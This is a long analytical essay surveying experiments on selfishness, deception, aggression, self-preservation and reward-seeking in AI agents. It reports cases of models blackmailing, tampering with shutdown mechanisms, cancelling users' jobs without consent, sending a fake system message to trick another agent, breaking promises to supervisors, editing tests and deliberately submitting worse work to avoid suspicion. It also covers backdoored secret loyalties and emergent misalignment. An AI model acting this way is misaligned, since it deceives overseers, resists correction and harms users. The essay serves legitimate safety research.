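This experiment shows an unintended and unwanted trait spreading through a population of AI agents, but it does not show aggression. The agents had no way to attack, cheat or even communicate with each other, and giving a short wrong answer doesn't require a motive. Pilgrim and colleagues write that the outcome resembles selfishness as Hendrycks describes it, because the agents cut their own costs while giving their customers useless answers. The comparison is fair, but selfishness in that sense doesn't require a motive either.

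The collapse also depended on a badly designed market that paid for answers nobody checked. Some real companies do pay for tokens without checking what they get. But a buyer who noticed the errors could fix them easily, because selection had changed only the prompts, not the underlying model. A correlation that nobody expects would be more worrying. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task in which they already knew that length and accuracy were linked. Their experiment couldn't test whether usefulness is similarly linked to rivalry, because the agents had no opportunity to be rivals.

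### When agents know what is at stake

In an older experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) told agents that they were competing to survive. Groups of 12 agents played a giving game in which each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents were donors, who could give units to a recipient, and the recipient got twice the amount given. Agents finish with 10 units each if nobody gives anything, and with an average of 30,720 if every donor always gives everything.

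No two agents meet twice, so a donor can benefit from giving only through reputation. A donor sees how the recipient treated someone else in the previous round. In theory, giving only to those who have given to others can resist simple free riders if *q* × *b* exceeds *c*, where *q* is the chance of knowing the recipient's record, *b* is what the recipient gains from a gift and *c* is what the donor gives up. Here *b* is twice *c*, so donors need to know the record more than half the time.

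The prompt told each agent to maximise its own units and added that the best-performing half would survive to the next generation. New agents then wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative in three of five runs, while GPT-4o agents became less cooperative in all five. In sample strategies from the first and last generations, Claude's opening gift rose from 40% of its holdings to 62%, and GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%. Although newer models have long since replaced both, the results show that competing for survival does not necessarily make language models ruthless.

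Both models received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why the two went in opposite directions. Selection may have contributed, because generous agents do well where others refuse to help the stingy. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This suggests that each model's own tendencies altered the strategies during copying. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition to separate the two causes.

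*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from agents bidding for contracts. Pairs of agents competed in 50 invented cases. Each agent knew its own true abilities, costs and timelines, and its only goal was to get the client to choose it. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the agents' claims, and an auditor, who compared the claims with the facts. After a session, an agent could reflect on what had happened and rewrite its own instructions once.

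Most of the lying was there from the start, although the paper's title suggests that evolution produced it. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models told at least one falsehood in 84–94% of sessions before any revision and 90–98% afterwards. Revision had a larger effect on how much the models lied than on whether they lied at all. For GPT-5, the share of turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%, and its success rate rose from 6% to 48%.

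Selection among agents explains none of this, because each agent learned from its own experience and none replaced another. The instruction to win is a more likely cause, and the agents may also have been imitating people, who often exaggerate in sales pitches. Ying and colleagues also told some agents to favour honesty, and one of these agents, which ran on Gemini, won every contract. But the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session from it, compared with about 3.7 from agents that reflected without guidance, so the experiment doesn't show whether an honest bidder would win.

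In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, on the preferences of a simulated audience. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose the version they preferred, and the training made the model more likely to write what the majority had picked. In a test of sales pitches, real people also preferred the trained Llama model's version to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases.

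El and Zou tracked five kinds of harmful content in each model, and nine of the ten rates rose after training. The largest relative increase, 189%, was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but the rate only rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. That would still add about 31,000 disinformation posts for every million published. The same training reduced Llama's disinformation rate from 7.8% to 5.5%.

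The instructions can't be the cause, because they told the models to be truthful. The obvious explanation is that training on winning messages favored persuasiveness, and falsehood increased because the two traits are correlated. However, one version of the training raised the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading from 0.9% to 1.4% while improving its win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Some of the increase may therefore be a side effect of further training, whatever the audience preferred. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. Another model trained on randomly picked messages would serve as a control, like the neutral condition in the arithmetic market.

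### Shared resources and unread messages

Agents can also manage shared resources badly without competing for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one user, against a single coordinator serving all the users. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64%.

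Inaction was a large part of the problem. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents did something with the budget, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. In another test, agents arranging group meals and trips often completed an order before reading a message with another user's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in reruns without the check. Agents fighting over the order would have had little reason to change course after reading a message.

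Some behaviour did look more like rivalry. Agents running on GPT-5.6 and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and never for Opus 5 agents. But runs with such interference usually produced a better result for the group than other runs of the same scenario, so the agents may have been making room for more important jobs, though users might still object. Selection played no part, because nobody eliminated or copied any agents in these tests. The models also had the same instructions, so the differences between them probably come from how their developers trained them.

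Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave five models a more direct choice. An agent has just enough time on a shared computing cluster to meet its deadline. A second agent then arrives and can't run anything unless the first gives up some of its places in the queue. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up places, 17 percentage points ahead of the least willing model.

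When the first agent refused, the second occasionally tried to trick it. In one case, a Gemini agent sent a Kimi agent a fake system message stating that the simulation had ended and that the Kimi agent must cancel all its jobs. Agents that received such messages generally recognised them as fakes. Neither agent's survival was at stake, and the trick would have freed the space the Gemini agent needed for its task, so the behaviour fits an instrumental goal better than a drive to dominate.

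### Hunger in a simulated world

The most dramatic results come from a simulation in which Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid (*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*). Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying still uses 1, while a food source provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. Their instructions describe these rules but set no goal.

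Where food was plentiful, GPT-4o mini agents reproduced without being asked to, and their population grew exponentially. In a later version with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini-2.5-Flash agents shared less when they attacked more, and GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce but rarely shared.

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They repeated the test with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the instructions. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked or shared.

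| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in "game" | Shared in "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight models never attacked. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model, so GPT-4o's 83% would be five attacks in six. With so few trials, even its fall to one in six is not conclusive, because a difference at least that large would turn up about 8% of the time if the extra sentence had no effect. The larger world also differed from the two-agent test in more than its food supply, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity.

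Selection can't explain the attacks in the two-agent test, because neither agent had enough energy to reproduce. Some tested models have been able to copy themselves outside such games, but that doesn't show they have a motive to do so. The instructions partly explain the attacks. They didn't tell the agents to survive, but they mentioned that an agent could "attack and kill" others for energy. But in preliminary tests, Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour with milder wording.

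They attribute the behaviour mainly to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. The set-up would have encouraged agents to imitate that writing, because it listed each agent's parent and descendants and asked it to describe its "thoughts and feelings". One agent apologised to its victim before attacking, and another added "No hard feelings".

GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% when the scenario was described as only a game, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign of a genuine survival instinct. But a drive should persist across situations, and the hunger and payoffs were the same under both descriptions. If the effect is real, a better explanation is that the model responds to the type of story it seems to be in. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which attacked half the time under both descriptions, is a better candidate for a stable disposition, although six trials are far too few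 to establish one.

Another test put survival in conflict with an assigned task. Agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area and were warned that stepping into the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro complied every time on both routes. Refusing to enter the poison could be either self-preservation or good sense about the task, since a dead agent can't bring back treasure. The other three models' compliance is harder to reconcile with a survival instinct shared by all language models. The results also don't fit the paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

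#### Later versions of the hungry world

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) puts newer but much smaller models, with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, in a similar world. Thinking uses up an agent's energy. A model with *S* billion parameters uses 0.015 × *T* × √*S* units in a call that generates *T* tokens, so generating 10,000 tokens uses 300 units for the smallest models and 450 for the largest. Answering an easy question correctly earns 200 units and a hard one 800. An agent that runs out of energy switches off until another agent donates some.

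The agents knew that they had to stay active. Hansen and colleagues told some groups to maximise their own energy and others to maximise the group's total. Agents with the shared goal donated energy to revive others, and sometimes switched themselves off by doing so. In one version, agents could also sabotage each other at little loss to themselves, but they rarely did. Agents with the individual goal were self-serving in subtler ways, for instance in the advice they gave to others. Both kinds of group used the same models and faced the same threat of running out of energy, so the instructions account for much of the difference between them.

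*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports that scarcity did not increase the number of attacks among 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent had to consume a fixed amount of food per turn to stay alive. When agents needed 2 units per turn, there were 76 attacks in one run and 85 in another. When they needed 7, there were 19, mainly because hungrier agents died sooner and the game ended after 20 turns instead of 60. Trade peaked at 29 exchanges when agents needed 5 units.

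This is weak evidence, because most settings had a single run. Still, Claude agents attacked each other dozens of times here, while the two Claude models in the two-agent test never did. The experiments used different versions of Claude, but their rules also differed, since an attack in Pasichnyk's world wounds its target but doesn't necessarily kill it. In *TerraLingua* (2026), another world where agents die without energy, some agents took energy from one another and some offered it. An attack rate from any of these worlds can't be assumed to hold for the same model in a different set-up.

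### Free riding without human stories

Language models might be imitating people in any experiment, so it helps to look at agents that were never trained on text. Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents that began by acting at random and learned only from rewards. Each agent earned a reward for the plants it ate itself. The most nourishing plant was rare because a useless weed crowded it out.

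Small groups of agents learned to farm the good plant by clearing weeds and carrying water to it, but only when wild food was scarce and the agents gave enough weight to future rewards. In larger groups, some agents learned to eat crops that others had tended, and farming broke down. Farming became stable again when Hamon and colleagues enabled it to spread between generations through social learning.

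These cheaters had no human stories to imitate and were not told to compete. A separate reward for each agent and a crop that anyone could eat were enough to make exploiting others worthwhile. Like the parasites in Tierra, the cheaters show that selfish behaviour can arise without a biological past or human examples. As in the arithmetic market, though, the agents had no way to attack anyone, so the experiment shows how free riding can arise but does not test whether violence would.

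## Experiments on the motives that training gives to models

The simulated farmers learned to eat their neighbours' crops without being trained on any text about theft. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about theft, war, revenge, good manners and self-sacrifice. A model did not evolve under scarcity, but the people who wrote its training text descend from people who did. Motives shaped by scarcity could therefore reach a model through that text, a route that the argument from evolution leaves out.

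Training by reward comes later and could add a motive that no human writer had. In both cases, it is hard to tell whether a behaviour reflects a lasting disposition of the model or only a role that an experimenter has asked it to play.

### Threats as a human pattern

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, apply the idea that models inherit patterns from human writing to models that threaten and deceive people. They start from Alan Fiske's four kinds of human dealings, in which people pool what they have, defer to rank, keep things even, or trade at a price. Written records contain all four, and they contain much more kindness than cruelty, because most daily dealings are between people who are safe and expect to meet again. So a model cooperates by default. Training on human approval strengthens that tendency but leaves the harsher patterns in place.

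On this account, blackmail combines rank and trade, because the blackmailer imposes terms as a superior can and offers silence in exchange for something, as a merchant might. Sornette and colleagues put it at the far end of a scale that also includes ultimatums, debt traps and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. A model can resort to blackmail without hating anyone or fearing death. If it is given a scenario in which it has an opponent, knows someone's secret and is about to be switched off, it continues the scenario the way people in strong but desperate positions have often acted.

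This is a plausible account of how a machine could make threats without a motive of its own, but it would fit almost any result. People who are about to lose their jobs also plead, resign, or say nothing, and surely far more of them do that than commit blackmail. If the models had pleaded, the theory would have explained that just as well. To make a prediction, it would have to include how often people with this kind of leverage use it. Fiction is a further complication, because characters in novels generally do use compromising information, and a model might have learned blackmail more from those plots than from how people actually behave.

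Sornette and colleagues come close to the motive claim but don't find it reassuring. They think the main danger is that AI will amplify human power and contradictions so quickly that it removes the delays and institutions that usually limit the damage. On that view, a machine that only reproduced ordinary human coercion could do great harm, even if nobody meant it to.

### Us and them

Psychologists can get people to favour their own group by dividing them over a trivial preference, such as whether they like paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 language models for the same tendency. They had each model write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and a separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. After allowing for sentence length and variety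 of vocabulary, a model showed in-group solidarity if its "We are" sentences were positive more often than its "They are" sentences, and out-group hostility if its "They are" sentences were negative more often than its "We are" sentences.

Of the 56 models that could simply continue the opening words, 52 showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. The researchers ran the same analysis on sentences people had written on the web. They also retrained three older families of models on social media posts by US Republicans and Democrats. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no bias.

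| Source of the sentences | Solidarity | Hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 56 language models | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Human writing on the web | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Three model families before partisan training | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same families after partisan training | 4.61 | 6.50 |

If 20% of a model's "We are" sentences were negative, an odds ratio of 2.15 would mean that about 35% of its "They are" sentences were negative, and a ratio of 6.5 would mean about 62%. An odds ratio of 2.15 therefore doesn't mean that a negative sentence is 2.15 times as likely.

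Most of the models were about as biased as the human writing. For solidarity, 44 were statistically indistinguishable from the human average, and for hostility, 42 were. Larger models showed no more solidarity than smaller ones and very slightly more hostility, so there is little sign here that more capable models are more tribal.

The best evidence that the text is responsible comes from a smaller experiment on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Hu and colleagues retrained it on the partisan posts several times, removing different amounts of the sentences that praised "us" or attacked "them". When they removed all the sentences of both kinds, the model was about as biased as before the retraining, or less so, and its solidarity almost vanished. Removing only half of one kind left the bias nearly as high as with the full set. The model and the training method were the same each time,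 so the difference must come from what the posts contained.

Later training also seems to reduce bias. Models trained to follow instructions were less hostile to out-groups than versions without that training, though they favoured their own group just as much. Models trained on human preferences showed less hostility and less favouritism. The second comparison is less reliable, because the preference-trained models needed a different prompt with extra context. In the few models that could handle both prompts, switching between them lowered the bias in some and raised it in others.

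Who "we" referred to in these sentences depended on the model's most recent training. After training on Republican posts, the small GPT-2 wrote about "the evil Democrats who have failed America". After training on Democratic posts, it described some unnamed group as "just as despicable as Trump supporters". A person with strong group loyalty doesn't change sides after reading the other side's newspapers for a week, so the model seems to have learned to produce tribal language without becoming loyal to any group.

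Parochial altruism requires an individual to sacrifice something, whereas a model gives up nothing by finishing a sentence. To test for it properly, researchers would have to let a model make some sacrifice to help other AIs in a way that harms people, or the reverse, and check whether it favored the same side when the story changed. The models tested, which include GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also several generations old. The finding matters more for the people who read what such models write. Hu and colleagues found the same biases in large collections of real conversations with chatbots, and a model can worsen a conflict between human groups without belonging to either.

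### Leaders in a nuclear crisis

Simulated wars come closer to testing violence. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues ran simulated crises with an earlier generation of models and reported that the models tended to escalate. Payne repeated the exercise with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing sides in a nuclear crisis.

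The models reasoned skilfully about each other, and the taboo against nuclear weapons did little to restrain them. All-out strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but they happened. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. Conflicts sped up when each side found the other's threats believable, whereas deterrence theory would predict that they calm down. No model ever gave way or withdrew, however hard its opponent pressed, though some lowered the level of violence.

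Role-play surely explains part of this. The experimenter cast each model as a leader in a confrontation, and a model trained on many thrillers and strategy papers can imitate how such leaders talk. A model might also well recognise that it is in a game, where nobody dies. In the grid world with hungry agents, GPT-4o attacked much less often when the instructions described the world as a simulation game, though there were very few trials.

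But imitation of the human record doesn't fully explain the results. Leaders in real crises sometimes back down, as Khrushchev did when he took his missiles out of Cuba. If the models were simply reproducing history, some of them should occasionally have backed down too. They may instead have been drawing on fiction and deterrence theory, or they may have taken the role as an instruction to prevail.

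A model might also escalate because it lacks evolved fears, which would make its lack of evolved motives less reassuring. In the hawk–dove game, every animal becomes a hawk if fights cause no injuries. Human leaders fear for themselves, their children and their cities, and those evolved fears are a large part of what makes them careful. Researchers could check this explanation by giving human volunteers, who don't risk anything in a war game either, the same scenarios and seeing whether they withdraw more often than the models. *AI Arms and Influence* stresses that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

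Even if role-play fully explained the result, it would still matter to an army that used such a model for advice. An officer who asks the model how a resolute leader should respond is asking for the same role-play, but in a situation with real missiles. Any harm would then come from people's poor decision about where to use the model, not from a drive in the machine or, in most cases, from misuse.

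### Blackmail and resistance to shutdown

In the best-known experiments on self-preservation, from 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave leading models from several developers tasks in simulated workplaces. The researchers arranged either a conflict between the model's goal and the company's or a threat to the model's continued operation. As Sornette and colleagues recount, many of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or other harmful tactics, although they could have refused or complied. Some did so after acknowledging that the action was unethical.

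A conflict of goals could be enough to produce the harm, even without a threat to the model. If a survival drive were the cause, one would expect the harm to depend on such a threat. The result better fits an instrumental explanation, in which the model was protecting its assignment, much as a robot sent to fetch coffee would resist being switched off before it finished. It also fits the explanation that the model was following a familiar kind of story, since the experimenters had supplied the secret, the deadline and very few decent alternatives. Blackmail by a model with access to a company's email would be harmful whatever the motive, but the explanations lead to different predictions. An instrumental motive should disappear when the conflict is removed, and story-following should disappear when the situation no longer resembles a story, while a survival drive should persist after both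 changes.

Researchers at Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working. Researchers at Google DeepMind then pointed out that the instructions conflicted, because the model was supposed to both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told the models explicitly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

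That is a strong reply, because a creature with a drive to survive wouldn't stop resisting just because its instructions became clearer. It probably explains much of the original result, but not all of it, since Palisade's researchers also reported that some models interfered despite explicit instructions not to. They attribute the resistance to unfinished tasks, which is close to LeCun's point about the coffee robot after its delivery. The natural follow-up is to announce the shutdown after the last problem and see whether any model still resists.

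*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports a more recent observation about the protection of goals. Højmark and Newman were reading transcripts of routine tests when they noticed the Chinese model GLM-5.3 reasoning about its own future training. Nothing in the test mentioned training, and nobody had tried to provoke the reasoning. The model sometimes worked out that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it considered this when deciding what to do.

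Omohundro predicted in 2008 that capable systems would guard their goals against change, and GLM-5.3's reasoning is at least the kind that this would require. As far as Højmark and Newman could tell, the goals it seemed to be protecting were good, and it was avoiding bad behaviour in order to stay well-behaved. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training, so that training never corrects it.

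### How rewards spread traits that nobody rewarded

A model learns many behaviors from human text, and training by reward then changes how often it uses each one. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation describes this change exactly. The population consists of possible answers to possible questions, and an answer's fitness is its probability after a training update divided by its probability before. If a trait is visible in the answer itself, the equation's term for changes during copying is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it. The change in how common the trait is then depends only on whether the answers that training makes more likely tend to have it.

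They tested the equation on a very simple kind of flattery. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The share of hints that were right varied across runs from 10% to 90%, and each run covered 1,600 questions with eight answers to each.

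Suppose half of the model's answers follow the hint, and 75% of those are right, compared with 40% of the others. If one training update makes every right answer 10% more likely and every wrong one correspondingly less likely, the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to about 52%. These increases add up over 100 updates. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every hint in a final test where all the hints were wrong. The equation's predictions closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured.

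Nobody rewarded these models for deferring to users. Deference spread because it was correlated with correct answers, as aggression in quail was correlated with laying eggs. In a toy version of the experiment, traits correlated with wrong answers became rarer, and a trait that appeared in none of the possible answers could not spread. Reward can only increase behaviour that a model already produces occasionally, and the earlier stage of training, on human writing, supplied the first examples of threats, lies and flattery.

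A habit of following hints falls well short of a motive. The model has half a billion parameters and could have learned a rule as simple as "copy the letter in the hint". To find out whether reward can produce a motive, researchers need to study a behaviour that adapts to circumstances.

### Models that aim to please the grader

During training by reward, an automatic *grader* scores each answer. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader will score highly and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which it learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

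Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty, and the other learned the opposite. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and were given a coding task they could complete only by using it. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

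| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late version broke the promise about 87% of the time. That rate hardly changed in the copy shown documents in which OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty, but it fell almost to zero in the copy shown documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, had similar results, with a small gap between the copies early in training and a large one late in training.

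This design addresses a persistent objection to the blackmail and war-game studies. Højmark and colleagues wrote documents that described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on it, so the models had no example to imitate. They also kept the grader's wishes out of the prompt, where a clever model might have taken them for a test. And they made the grader's wishes conflict with another authority's, because their early trials had shown that loyalty to one authority can look like loyalty to another when the two don't directly conflict. In those trials, a model that they had deliberately trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law preferred a certain style of code, and adopted the style because it reasoned that the leaders would want to obey the law.

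The researchers repeated the comparison with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, over 14 sets of tasks and four stages of the run. The models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the rival was the user, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. The models' behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other parties, so they were not simply becoming more obedient to everyone. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and inconsistent in the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

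The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was larger in two models that had learned to cheat. The nonprofit Redwood Research had trained them on coding problems whose automatic tests they could edit, and both learned to edit the tests. The shift was 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. The invented documents had nothing to do with editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have picked up a broader interest in the grader than editing tests required.

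All the evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) independently applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have differed in some important way, or the o3 run may have been unusual. It's also possible that the beliefs didn't take hold in Olmo, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe many times and warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

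Reports on newer models, several of them collected by Højmark and colleagues, suggest that o3 isn't the only model that behaves this way, though these are observations and not controlled comparisons. The evaluator METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Anthropic described a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that it never mentioned in writing.

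#### Why training might favour it

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a framework for measuring how much each training pressure contributes to a change in how common a trait is. Variety in training may create one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which works through a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

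An example with made-up numbers shows why that could happen. Suppose a model is trained for 1,000 rounds of reinforcement, and each round in which a habit helps multiplies that habit's odds by 1.01. If all the rounds take place in a single environment, a trick that works only there is reinforced 1,000 times, and so is the general habit of working out what the grader will reward. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick is reinforced only ten times, which raises its odds by about 10%. The general habit is still reinforced 1,000 times, and its odds grow about 21,000-fold. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking overtake the local tricks even if it is very rare at first.

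This argument has a gap, because doing what people actually want is also a general strategy. It works in every environment where the grader is accurate, so variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes, because a model that aims for a high score then earns more reward than one that aims to do the task. How often graders are wrong may therefore matter as much as how varied the training is.

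Developers can also try to make better habits spread. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI found that rewarding good traits in one area, such as health, improved a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. If that holds up, training can give a model wanted motives in the same way it gives unwanted ones, and neither kind has to come from evolution.

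### Does pleasing the grader count as a drive?

The late version of o3 arguably has a drive in the sense used here. The same preference affected its quotation marks, its promises and its reports to regulators, and it adapted its behavior to whatever it believed the grader wanted. A fixed habit, such as copying hints, can't adapt in this way. The weak results on some tasks are evidence against a drive, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model might seek high scores when coding but not in conversation.

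The experiments also don't show whether a model seeks approval as a final goal or an instrumental one. It could seek high scores for their own sake, or so that nobody retrains it. Both kinds of model would behave alike under supervision, but their behavior should differ if they learned that no grader could ever affect them again. A model with some other goal would no longer have a reason to please anyone, while nobody can say what a model that cared only about scores would do once it could get none.

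Either way, this drive would be unusual in an animal. Natural selection made foxes want food, warmth and a mate because those wants led to descendants, but a fox doesn't want to leave many descendants. A reward-seeker aims much more directly at what training selects for, like a fox trying to work out which traits natural selection favors. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might produce this drive because a single goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced everywhere. A model that sought reward only as a means to some distant ambition would need an extra step of reasoning to check whether seeking reward still served that ambition. Training never requires that step, so it might disappear.

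Such a drive doesn't obviously include group loyalty either, though Hamilton's rule might lead a biologist to expect copies of a model to make sacrifices for one another. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for what it is doing now, and separate copies generally have no goal in common. Many reward-seekers would also settle for modest concessions. Redwood Research therefore expects them to be easier to defend against than AIs that plot over long periods, and thinks they are more likely to appear.

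The scoring is the nearest thing to rivalry here. The method that Soubki and colleagues used compares each answer with others that the same model gave to the same question, so the answers formally compete for rank. But they don't interact, so none can raise its rank by making another worse. The free riders in the farming world also had no way to attack anyone, and training can't reinforce attacks that never occur. Training several agents in a shared environment, where one can raise its score by obstructing another, would remove that protection.

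Unlike the other answers, people run the grader. A model that cares about its score therefore has a reason to influence whoever decides the score, or to take over the scoring process itself, which Højmark and colleagues mention as the extreme case. Instrumental convergence would then give the model a motive to seek control, as scarcity did for our ancestors. Redwood Research thinks that far more capable systems of this kind would be safer than models that plot over the long term but would still pose an enormous risk of loss of control, so developers will eventually have to learn how to avoid building them.

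## Experiments in which people train a model to be harmful

Reward-seeking developed in o3 without anyone intending it, but some researchers make models harmful on purpose to find out what a person with bad intentions could achieve. Their experiments show that people can train a model to do harm, and that a model trained for one kind of harm may also do other kinds that its trainer didn't choose.

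### Asking for harm, removing refusals and training harmful aims

Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it for help with a crime. The model may refuse, and the company that runs it can close the user's account. The harmful aim is entirely the user's, and the request doesn't change the model.

A person can also retrain a model so that it stops refusing. This takes some technical skill, some computing power, and access to the model's weights or to a company's retraining service. Many programmers have what they need to do this to open-weight models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a small amount of further training can weaken refusals, sometimes even when the training examples are harmless. The retrained model follows more requests, but the aims still come from whoever uses it.

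Training a model to have harmful aims of its own, or to behave as if it had them, needn't cost much more. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used funding from a nonprofit to give openly available models a concealed political loyalty. But most people have no way to get such a model into a position where its aims would matter. A developer's senior staff, a government with its own AI programme, or a spy who can tamper with a developer's training data would be much better placed to do this than a lone criminal.

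An experiment at OpenAI shows that removing a model's refusals does not by itself make it hostile. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that had no training in refusing harmful requests. It did badly on a few kinds of question, for instance suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and scored 7% on a test for malicious and criminal answers. It became generally malicious only after the researchers trained it on wrong advice in a single field, such as law or car maintenance. The ordinary GPT-4o changed in much the same way when given this training.

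### Insecure code and hostile answers

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The users in these examples hadn't asked for flawed code and weren't warned about it. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the retrained model sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans. In other answers, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money or told users to electrocute themselves.

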